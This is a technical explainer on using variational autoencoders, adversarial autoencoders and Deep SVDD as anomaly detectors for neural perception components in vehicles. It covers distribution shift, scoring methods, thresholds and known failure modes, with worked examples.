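# Variational autoencoders, adversarial autoencoders and Deep SVDD as anomaly detectors for learned components

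## Why a learned component needs a check on its inputs

An anomaly detector for a learned component is a second model that runs beside the component and scores each input, giving higher scores to inputs that less resemble the component's training data. Engineers want such detectors in machines that act on sensor readings, such as cars and underwater vehicles, where a wrong reading can lead to a collision. One line of research has used three neural-network models that learn only from normal data: the variational autoencoder (VAE), the adversarial autoencoder (AAE) and deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD).

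A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network. A typical example estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and a braking controller uses that estimate. Papers on vehicles and robots often use the term "learning-enabled component". *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from the US defence research agency DARPA, defines this as a component driven by "background knowledge" that it acquires through a "learning process".

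Engineers judge such a component by its test error, the average error on examples that they kept out of training. For a component $f$, that average estimates

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $\ell$ the size of the mistake, and $P_{\text{train}}$ the probability distribution that produced both the training and the test examples. The subscript carries the whole condition. A larger test set sharpens the estimate for inputs from $P_{\text{train}}$. For inputs from another distribution the average error is a different quantity, and no number of test examples from $P_{\text{train}}$ will reveal it.

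A learned component can be much less accurate on inputs that differ from its training data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to estimate distance in a driving simulator and measured a mean test error of 0.56 m. In an episode with heavier rain than the training images contained, the error peaked at almost 11 m and the car hit the one in front. Comparing that peak with the mean exaggerates the decline. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network to identify the type of damage in a gearbox from its vibrations. Its accuracy was 99.1% under the light load used in training and 60.5% under a heavy load, with the same types of damage in both.

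Collecting more varied training data helps with the conditions engineers think of, but people use learned components where nobody can list the situations in advance. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, the page for the Vanderbilt University project behind much of this work, gives this as the reason for training a network and states that training data cannot cover all possible cases.

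The problem is dangerous because the component's output often looks the same when it is wrong. The distance network in the 2020 test ends in a single unit whose value always lies between 0 and 1, so it gives a believable distance for any image, with no second number to show how far to trust it. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, does have a second number. Its last step, the softmax, assigns each known class a share, the shares add up to one, and engineers commonly read the largest share as the network's confidence. Cai and Koutsoukos note earlier findings that this score tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. But the score can also be high when the prediction is wrong. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so these errors go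 unnoticed. They trace this weakness to how the score is computed, because an image's internal features can change in directions that leave the confidence, to a first approximation, unchanged.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded it, and so fails to warn the driver. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis and asked Tesla for more information in a letter dated 2 July (NHTSA, 2026), so the defect is still only alleged. FSD already has a system for detecting degraded conditions, and the regulator is examining that system. Adding a check gives little assurance until someone has measured how well it works.

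### Anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, $x$ is an anomaly when $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $p^+(x)$ is the probability density of normal data, which is high where normal examples are common, and $\tau$ is a small threshold.

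Some writers distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties within that set, and Ruff and colleagues illustrate the differences with cats. If the normal data are pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because a different process produced it. A cat of a rare breed is an outlier, an unlikely draw from the normal distribution. A cat of a new breed is a novelty, because the normal distribution has changed and the model needs an update. Essentially the same methods find all three, so Ruff and colleagues use "anomaly" for everything in the low-density region.

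An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The dog is out of distribution and the rare cat is not, yet both may get the same score. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that an input their method flags may be out of distribution or may be a rare example from the training distribution. An alarm is therefore a reason to doubt that the measured test error applies to this input, but it does not establish that the component's output is wrong.

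Other papers define these terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a broad survey, groups anomaly detection, novelty detection and three related tasks under one heading. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution detection" for inputs from new categories and "anomaly detection" for inputs from familiar categories that look different.

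Training a detector on both normal and anomalous examples is usually impractical, because labelled anomalies are rarely available and those that exist cover only a few of the ways in which an input can be strange. A detector trained to recognise rain and fog would not have learned to recognise paint on the road. Ruff and colleagues describe the standard alternative, which is to model the normal data and treat departures from the model as anomalies. The detector's only definition of normal then comes from that data, so harmless inputs start to score as anomalies when lighting changes permanently or a factory fits cameras from another manufacturer.

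### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input to a short list of numbers called the latent code (1,024 numbers in the 2020 driving test), and the decoder builds a copy of the input from that code. Training on normal images adjusts both halves until the copies resemble the originals. The squared distance between an input and its copy is the reconstruction error. For example, if two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.9 and the copy has 0.3 and 0.7, the error is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. Using this error to detect anomalies assumes that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar inputs worse than familiar ones. Training does not enforce this, because it includes no unfamiliar inputs.

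Reconstruction error is one example of an anomaly score, a number that is higher when the input is less like the training data. Engineers set a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when the score is above it. The possible errors are false positives, which are alarms on normal inputs, and false negatives, which are anomalies that raise no alarm.

Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 3 and 6, and two anomalies score 5 and 9. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because one normal input scores higher than one of the anomalies. A threshold of 4 catches both anomalies but also flags the normal input that scores 6, so the false positive rate is one in three. A threshold of 7 avoids this false alarm but misses the anomaly that scores 5, so the false negative rate is one in two.

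Researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, when they compare detectors before fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. The example has $3 \times 2 = 6$ pairs of one normal input and one anomaly. The anomaly with score 9 is above all three normal inputs, while the one with score 5 is above two of them and below the one with score 6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

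A detector with a good AUROC can still raise more false alarms than any driver would tolerate. The braking system in the 2020 test takes in 20 images a second, so a false positive rate of 1% per image would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. For driving episodes and other sequences, Cai and colleagues therefore count errors per sequence. A normal sequence with any alarm is a false positive, and an anomalous sequence without one is a false negative.

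### Four kinds of shift

Inputs can stop resembling the training data for different reasons, and the reason affects what a detector can pick up. Cai and colleagues (2022) classify these reasons by which part of the relation between input $x$ and correct output $y$ has changed. $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ describe how often each input and output occurs. $P(y \mid x)$ gives the correct output for a given input, and $P(x \mid y)$ gives the inputs that accompany a given output.

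| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | Rain streaks the camera image, which still shows how far away the car ahead is |
| Label | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | A person appears before a classifier that learned only aeroplanes and ground vehicles |
| Concept | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | A country lowers its urban speed limit, so the same town sign now calls for a different speed |
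| Label concept | $P(x \mid y)$ | $P(y)$ | A vehicle of double size drives ahead at an ordinary distance |

The person at the airport comes from a real test. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe airport images from Boeing in which "person" was the unknown class. A detector that combined a VAE with Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of about 0.85. The double-size vehicle comes from the simulator. It fills more of the image than a normal car would, and the distance network estimated that it was much closer than it was.

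A shift is a difference between two distributions, but a detector evaluates one input at a time, so it can miss a shift. For example, when a car moves from the motorway to a city, short distances become more common. This is a label shift, but each image may still look like many in the training set. A detector may catch an entirely new class, because each of its members can look unfamiliar on its own.

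New classes are a further difficulty because a score that adds up pixel differences can miss them. Rain alters pixels all over an image, but a new object may alter only a few. Ruff and colleagues observe that a dog with fur like a particular cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another.

Concept shift is an even bigger problem for any detector of this type, because by definition it leaves $P(x)$ unchanged. The town sign looks the same, but the correct answer has changed. Since $P(x) = \sum_y P(x \mid y)P(y)$, a change in $P(y)$ or $P(x \mid y)$ generally changes the inputs too, which leaves something to detect. Giving the detector the component's prediction as well does not help, because the component computes that prediction from the same image. Detecting concept shift requires comparing predictions with correct answers. The 2022 experiments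 cover the other three kinds but not concept shift.

Older papers may use different names for these shifts. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) lists only three kinds and uses "concept shift" for a change in $P(x \mid y)$, which the 2022 paper calls label concept shift. Both papers include the example of a gearbox under heavy load, but they classify it under different names. More recent work often keeps two main categories. For example, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) concentrates on covariate shift and "semantic shift", its term for the arrival of classes that were absent from training.

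### How the three models came together

A project at Vanderbilt University under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme brought the three models together. The programme aimed for what DARPA calls continual assurance, in which engineers give a provisional assurance of safety at design time, then keep monitoring and updating it while the system operates. Vanderbilt lists $7.4 million of funding from April 2018 to April 2022, with Gabor Karsai as principal investigator and Xenofon Koutsoukos among the co-investigators. Koutsoukos's team worked on assurance monitoring, which checks during operation whether new inputs still agree with the training data.

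Other researchers had invented all three models. The team needed them because established methods of scoring how unusual an input is did not scale to camera images. One method measured the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training set, which meant storing that set in the vehicle. Another estimated the density of the data directly, which is impractical with so many pixels. A trained network needs only its weights to score an image, and can do so in milliseconds.

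Cai and Koutsoukos began in 2020 by testing the VAE and Deep SVDD on the same driving episodes. Cai's 2022 dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, collects the work and goes on to cover a VAE that includes the component's output, then the AAE. Project slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list all of these detectors as alternatives for the same task. However, the 2021 paper tested the AAE on digit images, small photographs and gearbox vibrations, not on the driving episodes.

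The VAE and the AAE are both autoencoders, and the team scored inputs with them mainly by reconstruction error. They differ in how training shapes the latent code. Deep SVDD maps each input to a point without reconstructing the input. Training pulls the points of normal inputs towards a fixed centre, and the score is the squared distance from that centre. Deep SVDD is the only one of the three whose training objective was designed for anomaly detection, but the autoencoders have a practical advantage. They can generate several slightly different copies of one image, so the detector can use several scores to decide whether to raise an alarm. Deep SVDD gives one score per image, so the detector needs another image to get another score.

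## Training and scoring with a variational autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each input a probability distribution over codes, rather than the single code a plain autoencoder gives. The distribution is usually a bell curve for each number in the code, with its own mean and standard deviation. Training keeps these distributions close to a fixed one, the prior. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model as a way to learn the probability density of data. This makes it an obvious candidate for anomaly detection, because an anomaly is by definition an input with low density under the distribution of normal data.

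### From the density to a training objective

The model treats every input as the outcome of two random steps. A code $z$ comes from the prior $p(z)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The input $x$ then comes from $p(x \mid z)$, a distribution that the decoder computes from the code. The density of $x$ collects the contributions of all codes:

$$p(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz.$$

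This integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Averaging the image's likelihood over codes drawn at random from the prior would work in principle, but almost none of those codes decode to anything like the image.

The encoder narrows the search. Its distribution $q(z \mid x)$ concentrates on codes that could plausibly have produced $x$, and so approximates the exact distribution $p(z \mid x)$, which is as hard to compute as $p(x)$ itself. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over codes from $q$ leaves it unchanged, and the rest is rearrangement:

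$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(x) &= \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(z \mid x)}\right] \\
&= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\mathcal{L}(x)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x))}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed $\log p(x)$. Statisticians call $p(x)$ the evidence and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing $p(x,z)$ as $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ puts the bound into a form that a computer can evaluate:

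$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise this bound on the training data. The reconstruction term is high when codes from $q$ decode to something close to the input. The KL term penalizes any difference between $q$ and the prior. It applies to each input separately, whereas an adversarial autoencoder matches the overall distribution of codes to the prior.

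The bound is lower than $\log p(x)$ by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact posterior. Training limits this gap for normal inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. A low bound for an unfamiliar input can therefore mean that the input has low density under the model, or only that the encoder's distribution approximates the posterior poorly.

When both distributions are normal, the KL term has a closed form. One code dimension with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ contributes

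$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) \approx 0.82$ nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. About 0.5 comes from the shifted mean and 0.32 from the narrower spread. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input contributes 0 nats, but it gives the decoder no information about the input.

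The reconstruction term has no such formula, so training estimates it by drawing a code and decoding it. A random draw would normally block training, which works by calculating how a small change in each weight alters the objective. A number from a random generator has no derivative with respect to the encoder's outputs. Kingma and Welling moved the randomness elsewhere: they draw $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and compute

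$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon.$$

The code has the same distribution as before but is now an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For example, with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the code is 1.2. Raising $\mu$ by 0.1 raises the code by 0.1, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The decoder's error can therefore be backpropagated through the draw to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough when they updated the weights on batches of 100.

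The form of $p(x \mid z)$ is still open. Suppose the decoder outputs an image $\hat{x}$, and the model assumes that each of the $D$ pixel values differs from it by normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$-\ln p(x \mid z) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2s^2} + D \ln s + \text{constant}.$$

If the noise level $s$ is fixed, only the squared error depends on the image. Training on squared error is therefore the same as maximising a Gaussian likelihood with a preset noise level, which people often choose without realising it. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) points out that the usual loss corresponds to $s = 1$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this noise level is as large as the whole range.

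The assumed noise level $s$ determines whether using a code dimension lowers the training loss. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the squared error is 0.05. Suppose that using a code dimension would remove this error completely but add 0.82 nats to the loss. With $s = 1$, the error contributes only 0.025 nats, so the loss is lower without the dimension. With $s = 0.1$, the error contributes 2.5 nats, so using the dimension lowers the loss.

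### Noise level, KL weight and code size

Many implementations leave $s$ at 1 and multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$, which gives the β-VAE. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the Gaussian objective with $s^2 = \beta$, apart from the term $D \ln s$, which is constant when $s$ is fixed. (Rybkin and colleagues state the equivalence as $s^2 = \beta/2$, but their two objectives give $s^2 = \beta$.) Choosing $\beta$ therefore sets the noise level by hand. High values make the images lose detail, while with low values the codes can stray far from the prior and images generated from the prior become unrealistic.

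Rybkin and colleagues propose learning $s$ during training, in what they call the σ-VAE. Increasing $s$ reduces the error term but raises the term $D \ln s$. Their sum is smallest when $s^2$ equals the mean squared error per pixel, which is 0.025 in the two-pixel example. The σ-VAE can compute that value directly from each training batch, so $s$ needs no tuning. Training was stable with a single $s$ shared by all pixels, while using a separate value for each pixel gave worse results and was prone to numerical problems. Earlier researchers had seen such per-pixel variances shrink to zero.

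It is unclear how much this helps a detector. Rybkin and colleagues judged their models by the bound and by the quality of generated images. A shared $s$ divides every image's error by the same number, so after training it cannot change how images rank by reconstruction error. Any benefit must come from the different weights the network learns.

The derivation sums the error over pixels and the KL term over code dimensions, but common code averages both, which changes their relative weight. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 values. With 30 code dimensions, averaging makes the KL term about 410 times heavier relative to the error, so setting $\beta = 1$ in such code is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to about 410 in the derivation.

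The size of the code matters less than in a plain autoencoder, because the KL term penalizes only the dimensions the network uses. Kingma and Welling found that extra dimensions did not cause overfitting in their experiments. Detectors have accordingly used very different sizes, from 30 numbers to the 1,024 of the 2020 driving test. A large code can still let the network describe images it should not be able to describe, and a heavy KL weight can leave even a large code mostly unused. An engineer should check the average KL divergence of each dimension on normal data, which shows how many dimensions the network uses.

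### What to use as the anomaly score

A trained VAE gives several anomaly scores, which differ in how much of the network has to run on each image. In the table, $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are $L$ codes drawn from the encoder's distribution.

| Score | Formula | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ | Encoder once, decoder once |
| Reconstruction probability, as a negative logarithm | $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \log p(x \mid z_l)$ | Encoder once, decoder $L$ times |
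| Negative bound | The row above plus $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ | The same, plus a short sum |
| KL distance in the latent space | $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$ | Encoder once |

Reconstruction error is the simplest score, and it weights every pixel equally. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, replaced it with a score that accounts for how much each part of the input normally varies. Their decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each value. If a value is 0.2 from its mean and the standard deviation is 0.2, it adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2/0.2)^2 = 0.5$ to the error part of the score. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same deviation adds 8. They also average over several codes to account for the encoder's uncertainty, presuming that anomalies produce more varied reconstructions.

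An and Cho tested the reconstruction probability on handwritten digits, training each time on nine digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. The VAE had a higher AUROC than a plain autoencoder in nine of the ten cases, by at most 0.09. They changed both the model and the score, so the results don't show how much of that gain comes from the reconstruction probability.

For images and other continuous data, the score is a density, so it depends on the units. Storing a 784-pixel digit on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers its log density by about 4,340 nats without changing the picture. An and Cho are therefore wrong about continuous data when they argue that a probability makes thresholds objective because 1% means the same for any data. They used validation data to choose the threshold for their own F1 scores.

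Of the four scores, the negative bound is the closest to $-\log p(x)$, and its KL term requires almost no extra computation. On images it often behaves much like the reconstruction score, because thousands of pixels contribute to the reconstruction term and only a few dozen code dimensions contribute to the KL term.

Scoring without the decoder saves memory and time. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends scores from the encoder alone as simpler and more efficient than reconstruction error. However, these scores rely on the encoder giving unusual codes to unfamiliar images, which it is not trained to do because the training data contains no such images.

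### A detector built on a few code dimensions

Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed the latent score furthest for driving. They wanted a detector that could also identify the cause of an alarm, such as rain or glare, so that the car could respond to it. They trained a β-VAE so that its code dimensions would respond to different features of the scene, then kept only those that responded to relevant features.

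They first grouped training scenes so that one feature varied more than the others within each group. One group had rain at 5%, 40% and 50% of the simulator's maximum, and another had brightness at 9%, 25% and 40%. They chose $\beta$ and the code size using the mutual information gap. For each feature, this is the information carried by the most informative code dimension minus that carried by the second most informative, divided by the feature's entropy. A value of 1 would mean that one dimension alone captures the feature. An automated search over 50 settings took 14 hours and selected $\beta = 1.4$ with 30 dimensions. A grid search over all 360 settings took more than seven days and selected the same values.

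The gap at that setting was only 0.0018. The selected network may be a good detector, but by this measure it barely encoded separate features in separate dimensions.

The next step was to pick dimensions. For dimension $i$ and a scene of $m$ consecutive images, they computed the average change in its KL cost from one image to the next:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1} \big|\mathrm{KL}_i(x_{l+1}) - \mathrm{KL}_i(x_l)\big|.$$

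They then kept the dimensions whose $A_i$ varied most between the scenes of a group. This rule is a little odd. It favours dimensions that fluctuate more in some scenes than in others, so a dimension that moved to a new level in heavy rain and stayed there would score low, although it would be just as useful. They chose by judgement to take four dimensions per group, which left five distinct dimensions out of 30. They used dimension 2 to indicate rain and dimension 25 to indicate brightness.

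In operation, the anomaly score is the average KL divergence of the five latent dimensions. The detector continuously runs a statistical test on the scores of the last 20 images and raises an alarm when enough evidence of an anomaly accumulates. The same test on a single indicator dimension shows whether rain or brightness is responsible.

The test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a network that steers from camera images. After an alarm, the simulator's autopilot took over the steering. The training scenes supplied 6,000 images, including 2,000 for calibration. The five test scenes had 260 images each. One stayed within the training conditions. In three others, rain, brightness or both rose above the training range after two seconds. The last took place on a road that was not in the training scenes.

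The detector reached an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are justified, with recall, the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. The detector still had a sensitivity of 96% for its less favourable feature. Ramakrishna and colleagues swap the formulas for precision and recall. This does not affect F1, but it is unclear whether the 96% is precision or recall.

They attribute the result partly to discarding uninformative dimensions, and their comparisons mostly support this. They tested three other networks with both the selected dimensions and the full set, and selection raised F1 every time. In one case F1 rose from 86% to 96%, but sensitivity to the weaker feature fell from 73% to 63%.

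Selection also made the detector fast enough to keep up with the simulated camera, which delivered an image every 77 milliseconds. Scoring took about 400 milliseconds with all 30 dimensions and 74 with five. Since the encoder does the same work in both cases, most of the time must go into the statistics that follow it. This explains why a VAE scored by reconstruction error was quicker, at 53 milliseconds, even though it also runs a decoder. The latent detector used less memory, 2.5 GB against 3.6 GB.

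On the unfamiliar road, the detector raised an alarm immediately, while the indicators for rain and brightness stayed below their thresholds. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for this scene, compared with roughly 1% for pairs of detectors that had each learned a single feature. The comparison is harsh on the pairs because they also detected the new road, but their alarms counted as false since rain and brightness had not caused them.

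These results come from one scene of each kind, with thresholds set after trial runs, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it will. A trial on real street photographs from the nuImages dataset was even smaller. The detector gave no alarm on 30 normal images and flagged 65 of 70 images in which pedestrians or traffic were missing. The five misses came at the start, before the running test had accumulated enough evidence. Successive photographs of a street are not independent, but even if the 30 normal images were, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

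Real data also posed a more basic problem, because selecting dimensions requires scenes in which one labelled feature changes while the rest stay roughly constant. A simulator can generate such scenes on request, but in nuImages the labels were coarse, several features changed at once, and a person had to set the thresholds that sorted images into groups.

### Good copies of anomalies and bad copies of normal inputs

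When An and Cho left the digit 1 out of training and used it as the anomaly in their digit experiment, the AUROC was 0.136, far worse than guessing. The VAE had learned vertical strokes from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9, and could use them to reconstruct a 1. The 7 and the 9 were also hard to detect, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.55.

A VAE can reconstruct anomalies well because its objective does not penalize it for doing so. Wang, Du and colleagues (2019) argue in *adVAE* that the decoder is often powerful enough to turn any code near the prior into a convincing output, including codes that come from anomalies. The KL term contributes to this by packing normal codes into the same region, where anomalous codes may well land too.

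A powerful decoder can also fail in the opposite way, by learning to model the data without using the code. The encoder then minimizes the KL term by outputting the prior for every input. Wang and colleagues warn that such a VAE tends to overfit its normal training data and raise many false alarms. The problem is easy to detect because the KL term is close to zero in every dimension, which also makes any score based on the latent space useless.

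Their remedy adds a third network that turns normal codes into slightly different, artificial "anomalous" ones. The decoder learns to produce clearly different outputs from the two kinds of code, and the encoder learns to tell original inputs from copies. This gives the model some training in discrimination, but the artificial anomalies may not resemble real ones.

A VAE that copies anomalies well also has low errors on normal data, so an engineer cannot detect this problem from normal data alone. An engineer can check for it as An and Cho did, by leaving a known condition out of training and seeing how it scores. Looking at the copies also helps, because reconstruction error will miss an unfamiliar object if its copy is sharp and correct.

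Normal inputs with fine detail cause the reverse problem. Suppose the decoder can determine that an edge runs through a region, but not exactly where. It minimises its expected squared error by outputting a mid-grey, which is wrong by 0.5 at every black or white pixel. A hundred such pixels add $100 \times 0.25 = 25$ to the squared error, while a real defect that changes 50 pixels by 0.3 adds only 4.5. A normal image with many edges can therefore get a much higher anomaly score than a plain image with a defect.

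*Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) names inaccurate reconstructions as a main weakness of such detectors in industrial inspection. In its tests of how well methods locate defects, a VAE scored 0.88 out of 1.0 on hazelnuts but 0.22 on a fine grid. This fault shows up as high scores clustered along edges and textures in held-out normal images. A decoder that predicts a separate variance for each pixel can learn to tolerate errors in those areas, but it will then also tolerate real defects there.

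### When foreign images have a higher likelihood

Scoring with the likelihood itself can fail badly, although it fits the definition of an anomaly and might seem to avoid both problems. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of density model, including VAEs, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to the kind of image they were trained on. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore rate the house numbers as more normal than the animals and vehicles.

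House numbers are smoother and vary less than photographs of animals, and smooth images are easy to predict. But even a perfect density model can fail in this way. If normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of a typical sample is close to 1,000, and hardly any sample falls below 800. The origin has the highest log density, about 500 nats above that of a typical sample, yet samples practically never come near it. A perfect model would give the origin the best possible score, and it would not count as an anomaly under Ruff and colleagues' low-density definition.

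Raising an alarm for unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch the all-zero point, but it would miss any foreign image whose likelihood falls in the normal range. There are many such images when the datasets' likelihoods overlap.

Likelihood ratios try to remove the part of the score that reflects mere simplicity. In 2019 Ren and colleagues proposed training a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the normal data. The corruption destroys the objects but preserves general properties such as smoothness and background. The detector then uses

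$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

and low values indicate an anomaly. A smooth foreign image gains likelihood under both models, so the advantage largely cancels. This takes a second network and a choice of how much corruption to apply. Ren and colleagues developed it for models that predict an image one pixel at a time.

Xiao, Yan and Amit reported in 2020 that many such corrections fail when applied to VAEs. They proposed likelihood regret, which makes use of the gap between the bound and the true log density. The detector keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the code distribution $q^*$ that gives the highest bound for the one image under test. The score is the improvement over the encoder's own answer:

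$$\text{regret}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; q^*) - \mathcal{L}(x; q).$$

The regret is small for a normal image, because the encoder's output is already close to the best, and usually larger for an unfamiliar one, because the encoder was not trained on similar images. A smooth image has a high bound both before and after the search, so taking the difference largely cancels the effect of its simplicity.

The detector has to repeat the search for every image, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the decoder. A hundred steps of five milliseconds would take half a second, and a camera recording 20 images a second would deliver ten more during that time. This delay is acceptable for sorting stored data but hard to fit into a braking system. Likelihood regret also depends on the encoder finding poor codes for anomalies. If it finds good codes for an unfamiliar object made of familiar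 parts, such as the digit 1, the regret is small and the detector misses the object.

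## Training and scoring with an adversarial autoencoder

An adversarial autoencoder (AAE) uses a third network, the discriminator, to keep its latent codes close to a prior. The discriminator learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to produce codes that are hard to distinguish from those draws. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) introduced this adversarial training as an alternative to the VAE's KL penalty.

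### One round of training

Makhzani and colleagues update the networks in three steps on every batch of inputs. The first step is ordinary autoencoder training, which adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

The second step changes only the discriminator. Its output $d(z)$ is an estimate of the probability that $z$ came from the prior. For a draw $z'$ from the prior and a code $z$ from the encoder, the loss is

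$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\ln d(z') - \ln\big(1 - d(z)\big).$$

If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for the draw and 0.2 for the code, its loss is $0.105 + 0.223 \approx 0.33$. If the codes and the draws have the same distribution, the discriminator does best by always outputting 0.5, which gives a loss of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$.

The third step holds the discriminator fixed and changes only the encoder, to reduce

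$$L_{\text{enc}} = \ln\big(1 - d(z)\big).$$

*Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2017) gives this form of the loss. The loss falls from −0.22 to −0.69 when $d(z)$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Its derivative passes back through the discriminator to the encoder and determines the direction in which each code moves.

A VAE's encoder must output a distribution, but an AAE's encoder can output a single fixed code for each input. Makhzani and colleagues tried fixed codes, normally distributed codes and codes from a network with random noise as an extra input. They reported only the fixed version because all three gave similar results.

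### What the discriminator replaces

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that a VAE's KL term, averaged over the training data, is the sum of two quantities. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of the pooled codes, that is, the codes of all training inputs taken together. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z))\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z))}.$$

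The mutual information measures how much a code reveals about the input it came from. The other term measures how far the distribution of the pooled codes is from the prior. An AAE constrains only that distribution, not the mutual information.

Suppose the code is a single number. For each input it is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, and its mean varies across inputs as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.99. The pooled codes then have variance $0.99 + 0.01 = 1$ and match the standard normal prior exactly. The discriminator therefore cannot distinguish them from prior samples, but the VAE's KL term is still $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ nats, all of it mutual information. As the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the KL term grows without limit, so a VAE cannot use fixed codes.

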